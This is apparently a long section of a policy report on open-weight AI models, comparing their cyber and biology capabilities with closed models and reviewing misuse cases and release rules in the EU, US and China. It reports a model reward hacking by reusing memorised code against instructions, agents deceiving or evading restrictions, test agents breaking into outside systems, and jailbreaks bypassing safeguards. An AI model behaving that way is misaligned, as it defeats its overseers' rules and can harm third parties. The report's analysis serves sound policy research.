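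Closed models did much better in Irregular's other evaluations. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, though The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* notes that the tests were not identical. In another evaluation, a closed model scored 12 of 12, as Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reported. "At least once" is also a lenient standard, since a model that succeeds in only one of many runs would meet it.

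Irregular had seen a similar pattern in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. If that is a fair comparison, GLM-5.3 was about eight months behind on long attacks.

| Tester | Open model | Closed models at a similar level | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 7 months |
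| CAISI, combined benchmarks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, combined benchmarks | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | US frontier | 4 months |
| Anthropic, exploits | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4 months |
| Irregular, attack scenarios | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 8 months |

The lags for Anthropic's and Irregular's tests are calculated from release dates, not reported by the testers. In these results, open models are closest to closed ones on short, well-defined tasks and further behind when an attack takes many steps. Most of the lags are close to the four to six months by which open models trail closed ones in general capability.

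### Remembered code and other weak points

Some of GLM-5.3's success at finding flaws came from memory. In a separate test, Irregular added flaws to open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Code the model recalled from training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs the company examined. Noticing what has changed from a remembered original is much easier than working out from scratch that code is unsafe.

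In some runs the remembered code gave an early clue, and in others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached, so the 80 per cent figure does not mean that four-fifths of the successes were false. Help Net Security adds that Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it may not distort comparisons between models very much. It could still make every model look better at finding new flaws than it is. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the code is in the weights.

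A model's recall of its training data helps an attacker against popular open-source software, but not against a company's private code. V8 is open source, so recall could also explain part of the success on ExploitBench.

In another test, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular calls this reward hacking, the same kind of fault that led DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to exploit a loophole in Lean. A model that ignores a test's rules may also ignore a rule about which files to leave alone when someone runs it as an agent on their own computer. The Straits Times reports that Reuters had found at least 20 studies of deception, concealed failures or attempts to get round restrictions by agents built on Chinese models. Unlike in some incidents at American companies, there was no evidence that these agents had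 escaped their operators' control.

Public benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are, because developers may have trained the models on the test problems. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 14 points below Mythos Preview on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and 38 points below it on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private. The two tests measure different skills, so training on public problems may explain only part of the difference between those gaps. But both of the main cyber benchmarks in the assessment are public, and a private one might show a longer lag.

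However, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated what the open models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. A patient attacker would adjust the instructions and tools, or fine-tune the model.

The testers also have different interests. AISI and CAISI do not sell models, although CAISI belongs to a government that regards Chinese AI companies as rivals. Anthropic sells access to closed models, competes with Z.ai and wants governments to test strong open models. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Irregular earns money from security evaluations, so concern about models is good for its business.

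Anthropic has mixed interests here, since a finding that a free model nearly equals Mythos Preview helps it argue for rules on open models but is bad publicity for Mythos. Anthropic's main numbers also come from a benchmark that Carnegie Mellon University researchers developed and that others can run, and its conclusion broadly agrees with CAISI's. The capability results are therefore fairly reliable. Anthropic's internal benchmark and its sessions with researchers deserve more caution because outsiders cannot repeat them.

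### Capability and access

An open-weight model's capability lag does not measure the marginal risk of releasing it, because the best closed models are not equally available to everyone. CAISI switched off the companies' filters when it tested closed models' capabilities, but the public gets those models with the filters on, and some only after vetting. Without GLM-5.3, someone whom Anthropic would never have approved for Mythos Preview would realistically have had to use a weaker or more restricted model. The release may therefore have added more to what that person could do than a four-month lag suggests.

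The safeguards of an unmodified open model can depend heavily on how a request is worded. CAISI sent 30 openly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them, even when the testers added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round refusals. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which require a working exploit without stating a bad purpose. Security professionals make similar requests every day, so a developer cannot simply block them all.

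In tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that the group could not finish the cyber benchmark on it, according to The Next Web. This is evidence that a closed model's safeguards can hinder attackers, though they would also hinder defenders asking the same questions.

Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that work for many kinds of harmful request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The fair comparison for an open model is therefore a closed model that some users can jailbreak until the company notices. Nobody has measured how often real attackers jailbreak closed models or how long it takes them.

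Price matters less than access for a single attempt, but it may matter to someone making many attempts. A full run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. A criminal with $1,000 could pay for about 12 runs with an Opus model or 840 with V4-Pro. More attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and V4-Pro was much weaker at long attacks.

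### Biology

The evidence on biological weapons is thinner, and less of it concerns open models. SaferAI's evaluation found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks as well as hacking. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, which were dual-use, meaning the same knowledge serves both medicine and weapons.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, but less often than other Chinese models. The evaluators scored whether the model complied and how detailed its answer was, but not whether the answer was correct. A detailed wrong answer would therefore count as a safety failure, even though it could delay a would-be attacker by weeks.

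AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that leading models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment failed. These results are for frontier models in general. Good answers do not necessarily help someone in a laboratory, so it remains unclear how much a beginner could do there with such a model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group used AI models and the internet, and the other used the internet alone. Both attempted a series of tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus in a laboratory. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without.

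Those percentages represent 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76. With so few successes, the trial cannot rule out a meaningful effect in either direction. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, and a 6-point improvement would almost double the success rate.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent, but none of the differences was statistically significant on its own. In a pooled analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably gave a small benefit that did not get many people through the whole sequence.

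This trial is the best available evidence on beginners because its participants did physical work and had a realistic alternative. Its main limitation is that it used models from mid-2025, and by October 2026 nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial with newer ones. Open models have since overtaken the closed models of that period on general benchmarks, so a person could now get help at least as strong as the participants had, without any company's supervision. The trial suggests that such help alone would not make most beginners competent.

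The trial also provides little evidence about experts. In Anthropic's cases, the scientists who used Claude for work on dangerous viruses already had training and laboratories. A tool that saves such people time could matter more than one that teaches beginners, but no comparable trial has measured the effect on experts.

### Recorded misuse of open models

The public record contains several cases of people using open-weight models for crime or espionage. In the best-documented ones, the model did routine work.

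In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported that emails to government officials contained malware called LameHug. It attributed the campaign with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. The malware sent written instructions to Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which returned commands for collecting information about the computer and copying documents. The attackers ran these commands on the infected machine.

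The model added little, because a programmer could have written the same commands once and included them in the malware. Generating them each time may make the malware harder to recognise, since antivirus software often looks for familiar code. The attackers still had to write the emails, get the malware onto the computer and set up servers to receive the documents.

LameHug sent its requests to an open model on Hugging Face's hosted service rather than running the model locally. The service could have blocked those requests, and the attackers gave up the privacy that makes local models hard to monitor.

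A month later, the security company ESET described PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware, which is software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for unlocking them. PromptLock used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b through Ollama to write small programs that searched for files, copied them and encrypted them. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built PromptLock as a prototype, so it shows what is possible but was not a criminal attack. A real version would need access to a machine that can run the model. By the usual formula, the weights alone take up 10 GB at 4 bits, more than many office computers can spare, so an attacker would probably have to run the model on a separate server.

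Criminals have also sold chatbots for fraud. In 2023, the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, which its seller said was based on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. WormGPT wrote convincing emails asking employees to transfer money. In 2025, Cato Networks found newer products under the same name that used Mixtral, an open model, and Grok, a closed one. Sellers apparently use whichever model is convenient. A fraudulent email may need only good writing, which a small open model can produce.

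None of these cases required a model close to the frontier. They do not show how much AI added to the damage, because the same campaigns were not also run without it.

Closed models have been part of more serious incidents in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test, and Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, as The Next Web reported. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, argues that defences of this kind can stop millions of further attacks. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls that overstated, because a ransomware group can change its methods within a week and a hospital cannot. He has a point about hospitals, but the case shows that defenders already benefit from the same open models.

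In October 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3. This helps correct claims that the release had already caused a wave of attacks. Press coverage of the Anthropic and Irregular tests in early October is consistent with his point, since it describes laboratory results and names no victims.

Lambert's statement is weaker as evidence that nobody has misused the model. When he made it, the weights had been public for little more than a month, because Z.ai had delayed the download for extra safety checks. Investigators often need months to work out who carried out an attack, and they rarely learn which tools the attacker used to write the code. CERT-UA could identify Qwen in LameHug because the malware contacted the model while running. An exploit prepared in advance with GLM-5.3 on a private server would contain no such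 trace.

The lack of attributed attacks counts against the strongest predictions. If GLM-5.3 let large numbers of unskilled people break into well-defended systems, the damage would probably be visible even if no one could tell which model was used. Failed attacks, or a small increase in the output of skilled attackers, would be much harder to see.

### Models that fit on a personal computer

Nearly all the strong cyber results come from models that an individual cannot run at home. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which CAISI ran on data-centre chips. Anthropic has warned about modified versions of GLM-5.3, but Tom's Hardware objects that running one at a useful speed takes an enormous amount of computing power. A criminal group could rent the hardware, though a cloud company could then cut the group off.

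None of the AISI, CAISI and Irregular results described here covers a model that fits on a single gaming graphics card. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of smaller versions of larger models. GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded in one session with known flaws, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed every task on the internal benchmark. Neither is a good stand-in for a 14-billion-weight model on a laptop. OpenAI's worst-case tests used the larger version of gpt-oss, so they do not cover a model of that size either.

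General benchmarks are a poor substitute for tests of hacking ability. On general tests, the best models that fit on a gaming graphics card have matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. If that also held for hacking, a home computer could run a model at the level of Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027. But the leading open-weight models already trail the frontier by more on long attacks than on short tasks, and small models may lose track of a long attack sooner. Quantization to 3 bits further weakens performance on long tasks.

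Speed is another limit. AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens for one attempt at a narrow task and 100 million for a run on a simulated network. At 100 tokens per second, a good rate for a mixture-of-experts model on a gaming card, writing that many tokens would take about 7 hours for the narrow task and more than 11 days for the network. The actual times would be shorter because much of the total is text the model reads, and reading is faster than writing. A home user can wait, and no company will interrupt the run, but a slow model is less useful against a system whose owners may notice the intrusion and respond.

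In recorded cases, people have used GPT-J, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to write fraudulent emails or routine commands. All three models are small enough to run on a gaming graphics card when quantized. Small models may therefore already contribute to common crimes that need little technical skill, while the tests concentrate on rare and difficult attacks. These crimes are hard to count because few police or victims' records identify the model used.

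In biology, *Deep Ignorance* tested models of this size with written questions, but no laboratory trial has given beginners a model running on their own computer.

Testing the small models would be comparatively cheap. Evaluators could run AISI's narrow tasks on the most popular 4-bit versions with 8 to 35 billion weights, both as released and with their refusals removed, and report the results alongside the flagships' results. A similar trial with people could compare a local model with a search engine and a filtered chatbot on harmless tasks. Until then, claims about whether home-sized models are dangerous or safe rest mostly on tests of other models.

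## How developers and governments decide on releases

In late 2026, developers still mostly decide whether to publish their models' weights. The European Union and California impose duties on developers of the largest models, the United States has considered a ban on Chinese open models, and China has proposed export licences for its own strongest ones. Nearly all of these measures apply before or at release, while the developer can still withhold the weights.

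### A developer's options

A developer can stop at several points between a closed model and an unrestricted download:

| Choice | What the developer keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | Filters, logs and the power to withdraw the model | Qwen4-Max |
| Hosted access for selected users | The same, plus a say in who uses the model | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Weights for vetted users | A list of people who have a copy | Meta's first LLaMA model, 2023 |
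| Weights for everyone after a delay | Time to test the model and warn others | GLM-5.3 |
| Weights under a restrictive licence | Legal claims against users who break the terms | Meta's later Llama models |
| Immediate release under a permissive licence | Almost nothing | Qwen3 and Phi-4-reasoning |

Developers can also release a model in stages. In 2019, OpenAI published its GPT-2 model in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, over nine months, and looked for signs of misuse between stages. Staged release lets developers see early how people use a type of model, but they learn little from a small version about skills that only the largest one has.

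If a developer releases weights only to vetted users, a single person who shares the file publicly can end its control over who has them. Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a file-sharing network.

Licences are a weak safeguard against deliberate misuse because a person planning a crime has little reason to care about breach of contract. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes how Meta's open models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly forbade. Licences do influence companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. Meta's Llama licence, for instance, requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

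Money and hardware also affect whether developers publish weights. A company may publish them to increase demand for its other products. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese developers have too few chips to serve many users and train their next models at the same time. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve the models.

### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

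Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the company carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to flaws in their systems before publishing the weights.

The warnings were probably the most useful part of the delay, because attackers can't exploit a repaired flaw, whatever model they use. But software makers need time to write a repair, and users need time to install it. Security researchers customarily give software makers about 90 days before publishing a flaw. Z.ai could also warn people only about flaws it had found, and GLM-5.3's users can keep searching for others indefinitely.

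The two-week delay left little time for outside testing. CAISI and Anthropic published their assessments in September, when the weights were already public, so Z.ai could not have withdrawn the model if either had found an unacceptable danger. Despite the delay, Anthropic's testers later got past the safeguards with simple techniques.

Delaying a release by two weeks matters little to a company about four months behind the frontier, but delaying it by three months would nearly double the company's lag. Companies are therefore unlikely to wait that long unless their competitors do too. A delay protects people only if the developer is prepared to cancel the release when the results are bad.

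### Removing skills before release

Some developers now try to make the model itself less dangerous. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. They link these steps to China's proposed export ban on AI tools for serious cyberattacks. The companies had other reasons for concern, including an October report by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

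Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, considers removing attack material from the training data a good but imperfect compromise between cost and effect. Filtering should hold up better than refusal training, but it is harder to do for hacking than for biology. Outside testers could fine-tune the published weights on hacking tasks to measure how much of the skill remains.

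### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. Companies that offer such a model in the EU have four basic duties:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build products on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licences with conditions that depend on the number of users, such as Meta's, but allow narrow restrictions on dangerous uses. The training data can stay private, so a model can count as open source under the Act without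 being as fully open as Olmo 3.

The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The developer must then run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Theft protection makes little sense once anyone can download the weights, but the other duties still apply.

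The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can argue that a model above this threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, for example because many businesses use it.

A common estimate of training compute is:

operations = 6 × active weights × training tokens

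The 6 stands for about two operations per weight to process a token and four more to work out how to adjust the weight. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, the estimate is 6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²⁴. That is a little under half the threshold. The same formula gives these results for other Qwen3 models:

| Model | Active weights | Estimated training compute | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
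| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 0.9 × 10²⁴ | 9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 69% |

The estimates cover only pre-training, but the later stages used far fewer tokens, so all Qwen3 models fall below the threshold. Alibaba also released them before the rules began to apply, and the Act gives developers of such models until August 2027 to comply.

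The largest newer models do cross the threshold. One version of Qwen3.8 uses 95 billion weights per token. If Alibaba trained it on as much text as it used for Qwen3, the training compute would be about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the Chinese models with the most training compute used roughly that much.

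A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. Özcan and colleagues explain that because open models are hard to monitor after release, the code focuses on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to downstream users. Mistral reportedly committed to it.

### What a compute threshold misses

Training compute is only a rough guide to capability, even among models from one developer. By the estimates above, Qwen3-32B took about 45 per cent more compute to train than Qwen3-235B-A22B, yet it scored lower on the 2025 AIME, with 72.9 per cent against 81.5. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered only the weaker model.

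Distillation makes the problem worse. Microsoft used 16 billion tokens to fine-tune Phi-4, which has 14 billion weights, on o3-mini's answers. At 6 operations per weight per token, that took about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations, or about 1/7,400 of the EU threshold. This figure leaves out the computing that produced o3-mini's skill. Users can also get more from a small model by letting it think longer or try many times, which adds nothing to its training compute.

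People who modify a model are mostly outside the rules too. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who changes another company's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, that threshold is about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

Legislators can include distilled models among those a law covers. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. It would have applied to a large company's project, but distilling an 8-billion-weight Qwen model took only 1,800 GPU hours, which costs a few thousand dollars at ordinary rental prices.

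The threshold still has practical advantages. A company can estimate its compute before training starts, the calculation takes little effort, and small developers know early that they are exempt. The threshold also works reasonably well for the first model to reach a new level of ability, which usually takes the most compute. It fails when a much smaller model reaches the same level a year later. A rule based on both compute and measured abilities would handle this better, although it would need tests that developers cannot easily game.

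### American policy up to 2025

American policy on open weights has moved between caution and encouragement. In 2023, President Biden ordered the developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report to the government, and asked the Commerce Department to study open weights. In July 2024, the department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, reported that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time. It recommended that the government collect evidence, keep testing models and be ready to act if the risks grew.

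President Trump cancelled Biden's order in January 2025. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 left the choice between open and closed release to developers but encouraged open models, partly because the government wanted American models to become the standard abroad. The plan also told the government to examine Chinese models for signs that they followed the Communist Party's positions.

### The ban that officials considered

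In July 2026, reports appeared that American officials were considering a ban on Chinese open models. MacCarthy describes talk of export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for alleged distillation from American models. Nvidia led a campaign against such measures, including a letter from two dozen companies and groups.

According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), the US government had put no Chinese company on its Entity List over distillation by mid-October. The newsletter describes a narrower response: technical defences at American companies, limits on what public bodies may buy, and support for American open models.

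Putting a company on the Entity List is a poor way to keep its models out of the United States, because the list restricts what others may sell to the company, mainly American technology. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025, and the company still publishes models that Americans can download. A ban on use would need another legal power, such as the one the department used in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

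The government has instead tightened access to chips. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes a 19 November rule that requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The limit is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule took effect immediately, though the Commerce Department is accepting comments until 18 January 2027.

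This could slow the training of future Chinese models, open or closed, but it doesn't affect weights that people already have. The November rule also formally cancelled a January 2025 regulation that the department had said in May 2025 it would not enforce. That regulation would have controlled exports of the most powerful closed models' weights, but it did not cover published weights.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only if they are applied at the right points. One is chips, though only for large models.

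### Federal testing and a bill for American open models

The Trump administration began a voluntary safety review for AI models in August 2026. Few details are public, but MacCarthy writes that the review apparently excludes all open-weight models, both American and Chinese.

During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. According to MacCarthy, publishing them would have taken version 1.2 out of the review. That boundary is odd because Meta can correct a closed model later but cannot recall an open one.

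MacCarthy wants the review to cover open models and to become a condition for selling any model in the United States. He considers the current programme voluntary in name only, since companies that refuse to cooperate face the threat of export controls. If he is right, that pressure could work on Meta, but it would work less well on a Chinese company that earns little in the United States and has already published its weights.

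The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which advanced in Congress on 1 September 2026, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls this a double standard. The bill's sponsor, Representative Gabe Evans, cites growing threats to security and the economy from models made by foreign adversaries.

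As described, the bill would not ban anything. Regular public warnings could help a company choose a model, particularly if they included test results and judged American models by the same standard. They would be much less informative if they covered only foreign models.

### State laws

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, release a safety report with each new frontier model and report serious incidents to the state. The law has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing the weights counts as deployment.

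New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also targets developers of the largest models and makes no general exception for open ones.

In practice, California's law does not cover the open models people use most. ChinaTalk reports that, as of 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the largest were at about a fifth of that. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and covers some of them. A state that wanted to cover GLM-5.3 or its successors would have to lower the threshold or add a test of ability, and would still have to enforce its law against a company in Beijing.

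### How China balances openness and control

On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and sharing. Some observers took this as a promise that Chinese companies would keep publishing their models. Webster disagrees, because Xi's next point was about risk and keeping AI controllable. Webster thinks the government wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them.

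Webster thinks fear of dissidents is unlikely to lead to a crackdown. The strongest models need very expensive hardware, and Chinese platforms verify users' identities and monitor their posts, so an AI-assisted campaign would be easy to trace. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. The Chinese government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it evidently found their risks acceptable.

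Three months after the speech, on 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, describes two levels of control. The draft would forbid the export of certain tools for writing malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It would require a licence to export the weights, source code or design of a leading model.

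A model counts as leading if it meets any one of three tests:

- at least 10²⁶ operations of training compute
- at least 2 trillion weights
- a place in the global top ten for certain capabilities.

ChinaTalk lists four recent Chinese models with more than 2 trillion weights, including Kimi K3 and two versions of Qwen3.8. No model from Z.ai is that large, so only the third test would cover GLM-5.3. That test is the vaguest, because it can draw on general performance, specialised skills, the number of requests a model handles or training efficiency, and the draft names no organisation to do the ranking. The weight limit is clearer, but a developer can easily avoid it by building a model with 1.9 trillion weights.

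China's draft export controls would exempt technology that is already public. The ministry promises automatic licences for new open-source releases, so exports can go ahead once registered, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. According to Akin's summary, however, automatic licences would be available only for restricted technologies. A company whose new model fell into the forbidden category could not count on getting one, so it would have a strong reason to remove attack skills before release.

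Even if licences were granted automatically, the government would learn about a release beforehand. Officials could intervene in a particular case or tighten the rule later. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology also gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final.

The ministry would not restrict ordinary use of Chinese models abroad, whether through an app, a company's servers or a light version on the user's own device. It would treat installing a restricted model on infrastructure abroad as an export. This distinction favors small local models, which fall far below the limits anyway.

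Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 3 December. A temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies has been in force since 16 October. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that the duty covers licensing a model's weights to users abroad, and that companies cannot yet rely on the promised easier treatment for open source. It is less clear how the duty applies to weights that a company simply posts online. The registration form includes a question about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk takes as a hint that the ministry has such releases in mind.

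### Whom each rule can reach

A rule works through people or companies that a government can identify and penalise. Few of them can reach a private user who already has the weights:

| Rule | Latest known status | Can reach | Cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Developers that offer models in the EU, including foreign ones; businesses in regulated uses | People using a model privately; most people who modify one |
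| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Developers of smaller models; hubs, hosts and users |
| US voluntary review | Running since August 2026 | Developers of closed models that want good relations with the government | Open-weight models, as reported |
| US ban on Chinese models | Considered in July 2026; no Entity List action over distillation by mid-October | American hubs, cloud hosts and businesses | Chinese developers' own websites; existing private copies |
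| Limits on public purchasing | In use by October 2026 | Public bodies and their suppliers | Private companies and individuals |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Advanced in Congress on 1 September 2026 | Businesses that heed official warnings | Anyone who ignores them |
| US rule on remote chip access | In force since 19 November 2026 | Chip exporters and data centres; Chinese developers indirectly | Anyone running published weights on hardware they already have |
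| China's draft export controls | Proposal on 3 December 2026; registration in force | Chinese developers before release | Models already published; users abroad |

Most of these rules leave out hubs and cloud hosts, although they are the easiest companies for regulators to reach after a release. The EU could require a hub to check that a large model has its safety documents before listing it, and an American ban would depend almost entirely on hubs.

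China's government has the most influence before a model is released, because most leading open-weight developers are Chinese. American and European governments mainly influence what their own companies do with a Chinese model after its release.

### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose replacing the choice between open and closed models with degrees of openness, so that a model is more open the better its developer can show that release is safe. National AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biology and cybersecurity would define dangerous abilities and decide how to test for them. A developer would then present a safety case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence.

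The proposal sets no numerical limits, but it describes four kinds of treatment:

1. Most models remain free for anyone to download.
2. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but is valuable for science, only approved researchers may download it. Biomedical databases such as the UK Biobank already screen researchers in this way.
3. Other researchers can experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that does not give them the weights.
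4. Some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

A 14-billion-weight reasoner like Phi-4-reasoning would almost certainly belong in the first group. OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss stayed below the company's "High" danger level even after hostile fine-tuning, and Phi-4-reasoning is an older and generally weaker model. But size alone would not be enough to classify a model, because a 14-billion-weight model from 2027 might do what only a flagship can do now. Each generation would therefore need new tests, including some with the model's refusals removed.

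GLM-5.3 could belong in the second or third group because it nearly matched the restricted Mythos Preview at building exploits. Under the scheme, Z.ai would have had to show that release was safe before publishing the weights, and two weeks of internal checks would hardly have been enough. Researchers could still have studied the model, but companies could not have run it freely on their own servers.

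The LLaMA leak shows the main weakness of the second group, which is that one leak of a dangerous model gives every attacker the whole model. Leaks from a medical database are different because its operators can punish the researcher responsible, and the records do not become more useful with every copy. Sandboxes avoid the weakness and are safer for the few models that need restriction, although outsiders can learn less without the weights.

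The scheme also needs developers in several countries to follow it. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on a general index. They acknowledge that the index does not measure the danger Anthropic was worried about. Even so, holding back a model does little for public safety if a rival publishes an equally dangerous one.

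American AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can work together against security threats and distillation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests granting it on the condition that they publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. The companies could keep their newest models closed, and users would have an alternative to Chinese models. The paper describes the target as narrow, since the models must be good enough to compete with Chinese releases and still safe enough to publish.

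## The arguments for and against releasing capable open weights

The 2026 debate was mainly about the strongest open-weight models and whether a developer should have to show that a model is safe before publishing its weights. Hardly anyone openly called for a ban on all open-weight models. Supporters of release say it spreads power, protects privacy, helps researchers and equips defenders. Critics reply that a developer who makes a mistake cannot take the weights back.

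### The letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted the company's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, and American officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and let customers control their own data. They concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they oppose prohibition.

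They ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as an ordinary technique and want targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying.

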